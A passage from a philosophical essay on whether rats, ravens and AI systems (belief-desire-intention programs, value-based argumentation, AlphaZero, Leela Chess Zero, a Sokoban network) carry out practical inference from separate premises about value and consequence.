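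Lind ran the simulation with 500 subjects for the raven study and a similar one in which Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested orangutans and bonobos. It reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' better performance, which Lind attributes to their longer training and their experience with the useless objects. A version without the second number failed, taking the small reward more and more often. The simulation did worse than the ravens did with stones. It did better than the apes on a test that rewarded them just for bringing back a hook, which they had previously had to use to get the reward. The apes brought the hook back only 2 times in 16. This might suggest that they had been thinking about *using* the hook, but Lind finds the result hard to interpret, partly because some of the apes never tried to solve the problem.

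Lind concludes that these studies do not rule out an associative explanation. They leave it open because correct choices earned food throughout, so the animals could keep learning during the test. Lind recommends testing without rewards, as in devaluation experiments.

Lind's simulated animal would fail such an experiment, as the model-free agent at the lever does, because learning elsewhere that the food was disgusting wouldn't change its stored number for pressing. Adams and Dickinson's rats slowed their pressing before it had ever brought them food they found disgusting. This is better evidence for separate premises than a raven turning down food to keep a stone. To get comparable evidence from ravens, an experimenter could let them discover, away from the stone, that the box now contained something they disliked, and see whether they still saved the stone.

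### Inference or association

A rat that passes both the devaluation and the contingency test meets Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria, which is close to saying that its press is the conclusion of a practical inference. Dickinson and Balleine have also explained the same behaviour without mentioning inference, in what they call an associative-cybernetic model:

1. The sight of the lever begins to activate the movement of pressing, through an ordinary habit.
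2. This activates a representation of pressing, which training has linked to a representation of the food.
3. The representation of the food activates an incentive system, to a degree that depends on what the rat has learned about the food's worth.
4. The incentive system sends activation back to the movement. If there is enough of it, the rat presses.

Devaluation weakens the link in the third step, and contingency training weakens the link in the second. Incentive learning also fits this account, because the rat has to taste the food to change how strongly the food activates the incentive system.

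Links between pairs of things may not be enough for such models. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats could make two responses, and a signal determined which one would produce food. Each signal and each response had the same overall connection with the food. The rats still made the response that went with the signal, and making the food less valuable reduced that response but not the other one. A chain of simple pairings can't easily explain both results. The rats seem to have learned that when a particular signal is present, a particular response brings food, so the signal selects a whole relation between an act and its outcome. This looks more like a conditional premise about the consequence of an act.

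Associative theorists can add such a structure, and they have made elaborate additions to their theories before. Tolman found that after he fed a rat in one box of a maze it already knew, the rat immediately ran to that box faster and more accurately. Hull's school explained this without appealing to expectations by supposing that the rat made tiny chewing or licking movements along the way, which served as links in a chain of responses. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that researchers no longer favour such explanations for goal-directed action.

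If separate representations of value and consequence are enough for practical inference, Dickinson and Balleine's model describes how a brain might carry one out, since one link stores the consequence, another stores the value, and the press depends on both. On that view, there is good evidence that a moderately trained rat meets the value and consequence conditions, as long as valuing a food means storing a revisable estimate of its worth. None of the experiments tests whether the rat sees the food as *good*. The press also counts as an action in the same sense as a cat's stalking, though nothing a rat does at a lever could show that it identifies with a principle of choice, as Korsgaard requires.

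Boghossian would say that activation also passes from one representation to another in the depressed man. Unlike the depressed man's links, the rat's change with the evidence, as the plover's do, but every change so far has been a change of premise. The experiments show that the two premises jointly determine what the rat does. They can't show that the rat takes the premises to support pressing, since Boghossian could accept every result and still deny that it does.

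Experimenters could test whether a rat corrects the way it draws conclusions. The two-act sequence would suit this test, because a rat that performs the first act and refuses the second is already combining its premises badly. Suppose the rat stopped performing the first act without tasting the sugar again, and later gave up both acts together from the start when the experimenters devalued a different food. It would have learned something about how means depend on ends, not just another fact about sugar.

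## Programs that derive actions from stated values and consequences

For some computer programs, programmers have written down the premises and the rule that leads from them to an action. Nobody has to infer these premises from behavior, as experimenters must with a rat at a lever.

The best-known design of this type is the belief-desire-intention program. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) describes how a typical one chooses what to do. The program stores beliefs about the world and a library of ready-made plans, each with the conditions under which it will work. It collects the goals it could now pursue and the plans that would achieve them. A filter, usually a utility function that gives each outcome a number, then picks one plan to add to the program's intentions.

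The intentions matter because the program acts on its own plans. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, traces this idea to 1988 work by the philosopher Michael Bratman and two colleagues. Once a program commits to a plan, it has to schedule it, watch for obstacles and reject later plans that conflict with it. For example, a delivery robot due at the loading bay at noon shouldn't start a job at the far end of the warehouse at 11:55.

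Such a program has a value premise and a consequence premise, but Atkinson and colleagues object that its designer has already done much of the reasoning. The program can consider only the plans in its library, and the designer is supposed to have removed any plans with unacceptable side effects. Its utility function is fixed and assigns each outcome a number without giving a reason why one outcome is better than another. Thomason adds that researchers in this field generally assume that a program's desires come from its user.

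### An argument for an act, and how to attack it

Atkinson and colleagues start from a proposal by Douglas Walton, who studied everyday argument. Walton says that if an agent has a goal and an act is sufficient to achieve it, the agent has a presumptive reason for the act. The reason stands until someone raises a question that defeats it. Kenny devised a special logic for this inference, but Walton doesn't need the inference to be valid as a proof.

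Atkinson and colleagues thought the word "goal" covered three different things. Suppose a man in Liverpool has a friend in London who is about to leave for Australia, and the half past one train would get the man to London in time to see his friend. He could justify catching it by saying that he wants to be in London by half past four, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires him to say goodbye. Each answer allows different alternatives. If he only needs to be in London, he could drive. If he needs to see his friend, they could meet at Heathrow Airport. If he is acting for the sake of the friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

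Their argument scheme therefore has a separate place for each:

- In the present circumstances,
- do this act,
- to reach these new circumstances,
- which achieve this goal,
- which promotes this value.

The value plays the same part as the final answer in Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions. An opponent can attack the argument at any line, and Atkinson and colleagues list sixteen critical questions for doing so. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a seventeenth, which is whether other people's actions could change the outcome.

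Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, apply this approach to whole plans. In their example, a robot has to buy medicine and has three possible routes from its user's home to the pharmacy. It ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| By the path, then over the road away from the crossing | Privacy | Safety |
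| By the path, over the crossing, then through water | Privacy and safety | Good condition |

Each value in the table gives the robot one argument, either for a route that promotes the value or against a route that demotes it. Arguments for different routes attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same route. An attack fails if the attacking argument's value ranks below that of the argument it attacks.

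The second route has privacy in its favour and safety against it. Safety ranks higher, so the robot rejects that route. The third route has safety in its favour and the robot's good condition against it. Safety ranks higher here too, so the robot accepts that route. Nothing supports going through the garden. By these rules the robot takes the path, uses the crossing and gets wet.

The result depends on how the values are ranked. If the robot's good condition ranked above safety, the argument about the water would defeat both arguments for the third route. The other two routes would still fail, so the robot would have no undefeated argument for any way of fetching the medicine. This odd result arises because the user assigns the goal, and only the way of reaching it promotes or demotes a value in the example. In the original scheme, getting the medicine would itself promote a value, presumably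 the user's health, which could outweigh some damage to the robot.

The robot's arguments already deal with alternatives and side effects, but other critical questions apply. The pharmacy may be closed, in which case the robot is wrong about the circumstances. The path may no longer lead to the crossing, or a driver may fail to stop. Someone might ask whether the robot's own condition is a legitimate value when its user is ill. Such questions can be used to check reasoning as well as to produce it. *TRACE* (2026) uses Walton's schemes to audit the commitments of AI agents, and part of its score is the proportion of applicable questions that have an answer.

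A program that uses values to choose between arguments might also use them to decide what is true. Atkinson and Bench-Capon prevent this by assigning factual arguments the value of truth, which everyone must rank first. In a medical example from Atkinson and colleagues, one program proposes giving a patient no treatment because that is cheapest, and assumes that his blood isn't likely to clot. A second program has information that his blood is likely to clot, and its objection defeats the proposal however highly anyone ranks saving money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify the rule by direction of fit. Beliefs have only one actual world to match, but there are many possible futures, so people who agree on all the facts can still rationally disagree about what to do.

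A program like this represents arguments, works out which ones defeat which, and acts on the result, whereas the model-based agent at the lever only multiplies probability by worth. This is close to what Pettit required of a reasoning robot, which was that it ask how propositions are related and let the answer guide it. But the robot cannot discover that its rules for comparing arguments are bad. If those rules let a puddle keep it from fetching urgent medicine, it could not use them to detect the mistake.

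The program also has to be given its ranking of values. The philosopher John Searle, whose work influenced the scheme, argued that people usually arrive at their preferences by reasoning about what to do. Thomason describes a hiker who has forgotten her rain gear. She expects rain and knows she will get wet and stay wet unless she goes home. She would dislike both staying wet and giving up. She can see from these premises that she has a conflict, but she could reasonably conclude either that she would rather go home or that she would rather go on. Ranking comfort above exercise would settle the question, but that ranking may be what she is trying to work out.

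### Where an artificial agent could get its values

Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, asks where an agent's values come from, and begins with how the agent could store them. It could rank all the situations it cares about from best to worst. Pollock estimates that if 150 simple features of the world mattered to the agent, this ranking would need at least 2^300 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. A table of numbers would need only about 300 entries.

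The table is so much shorter because an agent can add numbers but not ranks. If eating ice cream is worth 5 and hearing a concert is worth 3, the agent can value an evening with both at 8 without storing an entry for the combination. It stores a combination only when the sum would be wrong. Pollock's example is eating vanilla ice cream just after a dill pickle, which gets its own entry that overrides the sum.

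Pollock's agent uses these values to select goals, makes plans to achieve them, and evaluates each plan by its expected value, including side effects. It has to compare whole sets of plans because one plan can change the value of another. For example, running an errand this afternoon might leave time to visit a friend but make the visit too rushed to enjoy.

Pollock accepts that having programmers type in the values might be enough for a simple agent in a narrow setting. But an agent that valued democracy would need the concept of democracy, which it could hardly have without knowing a great deal about the world. Pollock concludes that a sophisticated agent must acquire values like this while it learns. He doesn't think it could derive them from factual beliefs alone, because he knows of no plausible account of how anyone discovers what is objectively good.

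Pollock's solution is to base values on what he calls situation-liking, a general feeling of satisfaction that need not be about anything in particular. For example, a woman longs to travel abroad, and for some years she travels a lot and tells people that she likes it. But the flights bore her, she hates the food, and being among strangers frightens her. Once she notices this, Pollock says, it would be irrational to go on wanting to travel. He adds a correction for false beliefs. If a machine falsely convinced a physicist that she had found a unified theory, she would be content, but Pollock counts how much she would like her situation if she knew the truth.

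Some of the dispositions behind this feeling have to be built in, such as responses to hunger and pain in people and perhaps to a low battery in a robot. Conditioning would then attach liking to more complicated beliefs.

On Pollock's account, an agent can be wrong about value by its own standards, not just by a biological standard, as on Carruthers's view. The traveller can discover her mistake by noticing how she feels. De Font-Reaulx would treat her feelings as evidence of some further quantity, whereas Pollock leaves open whether any value exists beyond what this kind of evaluation measures.

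### Whether the meanings belong to the machine

A programmer could replace the word "safety" with "v3" throughout the pharmacy robot's program, and the robot would take the same route. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) likewise say in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* that their proposal works whether propositions have a meaning or "are simply strings". Their agent gives each value a weight, accepts a proposition only if it scores at least that high on the value, and acts to replace unacceptable propositions with acceptable ones. An agent that gives taste a high weight rejects a poor cup of coffee, while one that gives it a low weight accepts any cup.

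One could object that the designer, not the machine, judged safety to be good and recorded that judgment in a form that steers a robot. Searle made the general version of this objection famous in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for matching characters. The answers make sense to people outside the room, but the man doesn't understand them. Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand its symbols either, and that they have meaning only for the people who use them.

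Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave their program a puzzle that shows how much of the reasoning the designer can do. A farmer has to take a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. Without him there, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. The program solves the puzzle without looking ahead, by choosing at each step the move that best serves the farmer's values. In order of importance, these are keeping his possessions, making progress and having the dog's company.

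At one point the farmer has to bring the chicken back, which looks like a step backward. The program makes this move because Atkinson and Bench-Capon ranked rowing something back as less bad than returning to an earlier position, since rowing something back might lead to a solution. The program doesn't need to look ahead because they had already taken this possibility into account when they set its values. They later extended the scheme in *Taking the Long View* to consider more than the next state.

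The best reply to the objection is that a symbol's meaning doesn't have to come from its label. On Millikan's theory, if a robot finds crossings with a camera, and its walks go well only when there is a crossing, then it has a state about crossings, whatever the programmer called that state.

An agent could also learn its premises about consequences instead of getting them from a designer. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) develops the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's idea that people judge how good a means is partly by their past experience with it. Someone who wants to open a parcel can recall how well a knife and a pair of scissors worked before. She may later revise her judgment, since the next parcel may be different. A program could learn premises about means by keeping a similar record.

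Value premises are harder to attribute to the machine, because a camera can detect a crossing but can't detect that safety is good. Pollock's account helps because an agent of the type he describes could come to value something its designer had never thought of, and could stop valuing it after a bad experience. The designer would still have chosen the agent's most basic likings, but evolution gave people theirs, and we don't usually say that their value judgments therefore belong to evolution.

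This reply makes a reasonable case for Pollock's agent but not for the pharmacy robot. The robot's ranking of values would never change, however badly its walks turned out. A Humean can still say that the robot has ends and doesn't need to judge them good. If practical inference does require such a judgment, the robot fails because it can't find out that it has ranked its values badly. Its use of symbols doesn't disqualify it, since Pollock's agent uses them too.

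### Assuming success and working backwards

Other programs treat choosing an action as a problem in probability. In 2003 Hagai Attias proposed that a planner could treat its starting point and its goal as observed, and infer which actions probably came between them. In a 2012 review, "Planning as Inference", Matthew Botvinick and Marc Toussaint discussed the idea as a theory of how brains plan. Sergey Levine set out a version for reinforcement learning in a 2018 tutorial.

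A program of this type assumes that it succeeds and asks which act would have made success likely. To do this it has to turn rewards into probabilities. In Levine's version no reward is higher than 0, and the probability of success is the exponential of the reward:

P(success | outcome) = exp(reward)

A reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of about 0.37, and a reward of −3 gives it about 0.05. The exponential is convenient for plans with several steps because multiplying the probabilities of success at each step gives the exponential of the total reward. If the program knows exactly what each act will lead to and starts with no preference among plans, the most probable plan given success at every step is therefore the one with the highest total reward.

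Problems arise when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a program is choosing a route for a car, and its reward is minus the number of minutes the car is late. The main road always makes the car three minutes late. A shortcut gets it there on time if a gate is open, which happens one day in ten, and otherwise makes it ten minutes late. The program gives each route a probability of one half before taking success into account.

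| | Main road | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward | −3 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
| Probability of success | exp(−3) ≈ 0.050 | 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.100 |
| Probability of the route, given success | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the route after correction | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Conditioning on success favours the shortcut by about two to one, although the shortcut makes the car nine minutes late on average. The probability calculation is correct. Anyone who learned afterwards that the trip had succeeded in this sense should suspect that the car took the shortcut, and if it did, the gate was almost certainly open. But someone still choosing a route has no such evidence about the gate.

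The units of reward also affect the outcome. If a reward of −1 stood for ten minutes instead of one, the probabilities of success would be about 0.74 for the main road and 0.43 for the shortcut, and the program would favour the main road. Ranking the routes by expected reward gives the same order in any units.

The standard correction, which Levine explains, stops the program from revising its belief that the gate has a one-in-ten chance of being open. With that chance fixed, the program looks for the route probabilities that come closest to the result of conditioning on success. Each route's probability should then be proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the program averages the rewards before taking the exponential. This gives exp(−3) for the main road and exp(−9) for the shortcut, which favours the main road by about 400 to one. The same rule maximizes expected reward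 plus a bonus, called entropy, for spreading probability over several acts, which is why the shortcut keeps a small chance of being chosen.

### A forecast or a decision

Even the corrected calculation can look like theoretical reasoning, because it ends in a probability that the car takes a certain route. A passenger who knew how the program worked could use the same calculation to predict the car's route without deciding anything.

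On Anscombe's view, a difference in how statements are used is enough to make an inference practical. Her gardener and botanist, for example, use the same statements differently. The program assumes success without evidence and steers the car accordingly, which suggests that its inference is practical.

The gate example shows that explaining and planning require different calculations. Someone explaining a successful trip should revise her beliefs about both the route and the gate. When planning a trip, she can choose the route but can't influence the gate, so assuming success should change only her choice of route. The correction builds this restriction into the mathematics. Like Atkinson and Bench-Capon's rule that truth comes first, it prevents an agent's desires from changing its beliefs.

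Without the correction, the program partly mixes value with consequence, because assuming a good outcome raises the probability it assigns to the gate being open. With the correction, the rewards supply the value premise and the probabilities the consequence premise, and the route depends on both. This counts as practical inference on the view that separate representations are enough, but Boghossian would not accept it, because the program doesn't take anything to support its choice of route.

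Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, treats preferences as expectations. A thirsty animal, for example, "expects" that it will not be thirsty. According to the theory, an agent expects to end up in the states it prefers, infers from this what it will do, and then does it. Forecasting an action and deciding on it are therefore not separate in this theory, because the agent's prediction brings about the action.

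Active inference would convert the car's rewards into expected frequencies of arrival times. Scaling the exponentials to add up to 1 gives about 0.95 for arriving on time, 0.05 for three minutes late and 0.00004 for ten minutes late. The agent also predicts the results of each route. For the shortcut, these are a 0.1 probability of arriving on time and 0.9 of arriving ten minutes late. It then prefers the route whose predicted results diverge least from the expected frequencies. If the agent can always tell how late it is, the usual measure of divergence is about 3.0 for the main road and 8.7 for the shortcut, so it takes the main road and avoids the mistake about the gate.

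However, the agent now has two sets of probabilities for the same arrival times. If it learns that the gate is open more often than it thought, it revises its prediction for the shortcut, but it still "expects" to be on time in 95 per cent of cases. This supports the objection that Yon, Heyes and Press raised to such theories. An expectation that stays the same however often the car is late has the direction of fit of a desire. If the agent revised it as it revises its predictions, a run of late arrivals would lead it to prefer being late.

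## Learning systems that come to plan

Engineers can program a system to plan, or they can train it and see what it learns to do. Reinforcement learning uses the second approach, at least in part. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency comes in several forms. He claims that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

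### Agents and classifiers

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out an argument for the first claim. It starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action when thought governs it, and that only learning can put thought in charge. Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Dretske requires three things:

1. Some internal state of the bird goes with a feature of its surroundings, here the presence of red pellets.
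2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state goes with red pellets.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it gave an answer for each picture, received the correct label and adjusted its connections. A pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation it learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurred. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it isn't an agent, because it has a function, as a heart does, without pursuing any goal.

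According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score, makes moves that affect what happens next in the game. It isn't told the right move, only how the score changes, and the only way to reach a high score later may be to make a move that scores no points now.

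DQN learns much as Lind's simulated ravens did, by passing credit back from later moves to earlier ones. Suppose shooting an alien earns 1 point and ends the round, while climbing a ladder earns nothing but lets the program grab a fruit worth 10 at the top. If the program credits each move with nine tenths of the next move's value, then with enough practice its estimate for grabbing the fruit approaches 10 and its estimate for climbing approaches 9, so it climbs instead of shooting.

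The program learned to climb because climbing led to fruit. But at the foot of the ladder it has only the number 9, which a different prize could also have produced. Like the model-free agent at the lever, it chooses without using any premise about the consequences of its action.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency, so DQN would not count as an agent. Butlin needs such models only for his second claim. The disagreement is partly about what to call an agent. Either way, practical reasoning depends on whether the system represents what its acts would lead to.

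### From search to reasons

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi, does represent this. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game. It also has a neural network, which it trained by playing against itself. For any position, the network suggests moves worth considering and estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with a draw at 0. To choose a move, the program does the following:

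1. It follows a promising line of moves from the current position, using the rules, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates how good that position is.
3. The program adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the line.
4. It repeats this many times. It favours moves with high averages, along with moves that the network recommends and it has seldom tried.
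5. It plays the move it has examined most often.

Suppose the network rates capturing a queen highly, but the capture lets the opponent give checkmate two moves later. Once the search finds the checkmate, the average for the capture falls and the program spends its remaining time on other moves. It has represented what the capture would lead to and how bad that would be, and it rejects the capture because of both. On the view that separate representations of value and consequence are enough, it is natural to call this acting for a reason.

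Changing what the results are worth shows how separate the two premises are. If AlphaZero needed only a draw in the last game of a tournament to win the title, a draw would be worth as much as a win. Consider one position where neither side can make progress and a draw is certain, and another where each side has an even chance of winning. The network rates both at 0. Under the new values the first is worth 1 and the second is still worth 0, but the network gives only a single number, which is the same for both. The program can apply the new values to the result itself only where its search reaches the end of the game.

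So AlphaZero has separate premises about the next several moves and a blend of the two beyond that, much as Daw and colleagues expected of any agent with limited time. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built along similar lines, keeps them further apart, because its network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If these are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the position was worth 0 under the old values and is worth 0.8 under the new ones, with no retraining. (The probabilities still assume that both sides will play to win, so the answer is only approximate.)

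MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of its environment instead of being given the rules, and searches through that model. The model is trained to predict what the search needs, which is the reward, the value of a situation and the moves likely to be worth trying. It is not trained to predict what the board or screen will look like. If MuZero worked at the lever, it could learn that pressing leads to a reward of 1 without learning that the reward is sugar. If sugar then made it ill away from the lever, it might well go on predicting a reward of 1, whereas the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment pressed less after sugar had been paired with illness.

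Forward search alone therefore does not give an agent two premises, because that also depends on what its model predicts. Someone who finds MuZero's choices reasonable could point out that it still compares sequences of acts by their expected results, which DQN does not do. But if acting for a reason requires a value that the agent can revise separately from its predictions, Butlin's second claim fits AlphaZero near the end of a game better than MuZero.

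The inference condition is harder to assess. AlphaZero's search corrects its network's initial estimates, and training then adjusts the network to bring those estimates closer to the search results. But like the model-based agent at the lever, AlphaZero cannot detect when its method of combining estimates is poor.

### Looking ahead without a search

Engineers wrote the search procedure in these programs, but a system might also learn to look ahead without one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed Leela's search and found evidence of look-ahead in the network alone. The network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and gives a probability for each legal move. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

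Leela could play this well by recognizing good patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. To find positions where patterns would not be enough, Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. A pawn takes the knight, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should influence the choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

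Leela keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example one with an added piece that spoils the solution. Then they copied the activity for a single square at a single layer from the second run into the first. Copying the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the square of the first move because both obviously matter, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

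They also found that one component in the twelfth layer often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. The researchers set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the player's next move correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used a network with random connections.

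The puzzles were unusually favourable for detecting look-ahead. Many involve sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues tested only a single line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela does consider several sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this depends heavily on the position.

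Looking ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which another move displaces the correct one before the network gives its final answer. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. This resembles Boysen's explanation of Sheba, the chimpanzee who may have known that pointing at fewer sweets would get her more but could not stop herself from pointing at the larger pile. It also resembles acting against one's better judgment, though less closely, because nothing suggests that Leela has judged that it ought to play the correct move.

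Leela also complicates Butlin's account of minimal agency. This version of the network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches. Like AlexNet, it was given the answer to copy for each training example. By Butlin's criterion, the network alone seems not to be an agent, even though it looks ahead. DQN is an agent by that criterion but does not look ahead. A system can evidently learn to represent consequences without learning to pursue a goal, and vice versa.

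### Plans in a puzzle game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward. The network has no built-in model of its environment and no search procedure, but it has a memory that lasts from one move to the next and is updated three times before each move.

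Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this design behave as if they plan. The networks solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving, and they outperform MuZero at the game. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those evaluations influence what it does.

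The researchers guessed that a plan in this network might represent, for every square, whether the player will step onto it later and from which direction, and whether a box will leave it and which way the box will go. They trained probes to predict these facts from the network's memory, and these did far better than probes given only the board. On a map of the grid, the memory probes' predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

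The network builds these paths gradually, extending some forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In some examples it replaces an obvious route that a wall blocks with a longer one, or changes which target a box will go to. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra updates, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

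What the probes found could still be a by-product. Someone who knows a commuter well can predict his route home even if the commuter never thinks about it. Similarly, a probe might find future moves in a network's memory because the memory contains whatever will cause them, even if the network uses no representation of the moves themselves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its memory so that it marked the squares on the short route as never to be used and the start of the long route as the next step. If these representations are the network's plan, it should take the long route.

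The table shows the percentage of puzzles the network then solved by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers also made random changes of about the same size, and the results varied widely.

| Layer altered | Player's route, planned change | Player's route, random change | Box's route, planned change | Box's route, random change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
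| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Observing behaviour could never have established this, because a planner and a set of rules of thumb can choose the same moves. A devaluation experiment provides better evidence because it changes the animal's circumstances in a way that should affect one mechanism and not the other, but researchers still have to infer the representation from what the rat does. Here the researchers changed the representation itself and left the puzzle alone. The network then did what the altered plan described, whereas arbitrary damage might only have made it play worse. The content of the state determined which movement followed, as the case of Davidson's climber also seemed to require.

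It is less clear what premises lie behind the plan. "This box will go left" describes both what the network will do and what will happen, so it could be an intention as much as a belief about consequences. Bush and colleagues did not look for a separate representation of how good a route is. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mostly from examples in which it drops a bad one. To find a value premise, researchers would have to locate what makes the short route preferable to the network and change only that. If the network then chose the long route without further intervention, it would be much more like the rat that stops pressing for a sickening food.

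Bush and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. Sokoban rewards planning more than most tasks do, and this network's memory has the same layout as the grid. However, they found similar evidence in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

### A model that anyone could recover

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) suggests more generally that capable agents must learn what their acts lead to, at least if they can pursue many different goals. This goes against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to it.

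They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the effects of its actions do not change over time. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Goals can be long sequences, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher, then return to the charger", and can offer alternatives. A goal's depth, *n*, is the length of its longest sequence. The agent may be imperfect, with a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

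The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often the lever gives sugar but can only watch what the agent chooses. She gives it this goal: "Press the lever ten times, and either get sugar at most *r* times or get it more than *r* times." The agent's first action commits it to one of the alternatives. If the lever works 80 per cent of the time, the chance of getting sugar at most seven times is 0.32, so when *r* is 7, a perfect agent bets on more than seven. The chance of at most eight is 0.62, so when *r* is 8, it bets on at most eight. This switch shows that the typical number of successes is eight in ten. Using 100 presses would give a finer estimate.

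An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only where the bets are close. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must still choose the better side when *r* is 7, because the worse side has less than half its chance. When *r* is 8 it could choose either side, and when *r* is 9 it has to choose "at most". So its switch comes at 8 or 9. Repeating the procedure for each action in each state gives a complete model of the environment. If *p* is the true probability of some result, the error in the estimate is at most

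√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lever, where *p* is 0.8, this gives the following limits:

| Failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 guarantees a model as accurate as a perfect agent does on goals of depth 101. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand times, even a perfect agent at depth 101 guarantees an estimate only to within about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability.

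An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not know exactly how likely each action is to succeed. To get sugar on its next move, it needs to know only that the lever is more likely than the chain to deliver it, and it will choose the lever whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 or 0.51 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent were perfect.

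They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only partly and to agents that choose partly at random, provided the random agents' failure rate is below one half.

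An agent can contain a model without using it to plan. A traveller might carry a booklet that lists the best first train for every journey, including journeys with several stops and a choice of destinations. Someone with enough patience could reconstruct the railway map from the booklet. Whoever compiled it may have reasoned about the map, but the traveller only looks up her journey and boards the train. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

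A devaluation test would not distinguish the traveller with the booklet from one with a map. If she no longer wants to go to the seaside, she looks up the museum instead and catches the right train at once. The difference would show if a railway line closed. A traveller with a map could cross out the line and work out every affected journey again, while the traveller with the booklet would have hundreds of wrong entries and have to discover them one at a time. So for an agent that can already pursue many goals, a better test is to change one fact about what leads to what and see whether all the choices that depend on it change together.

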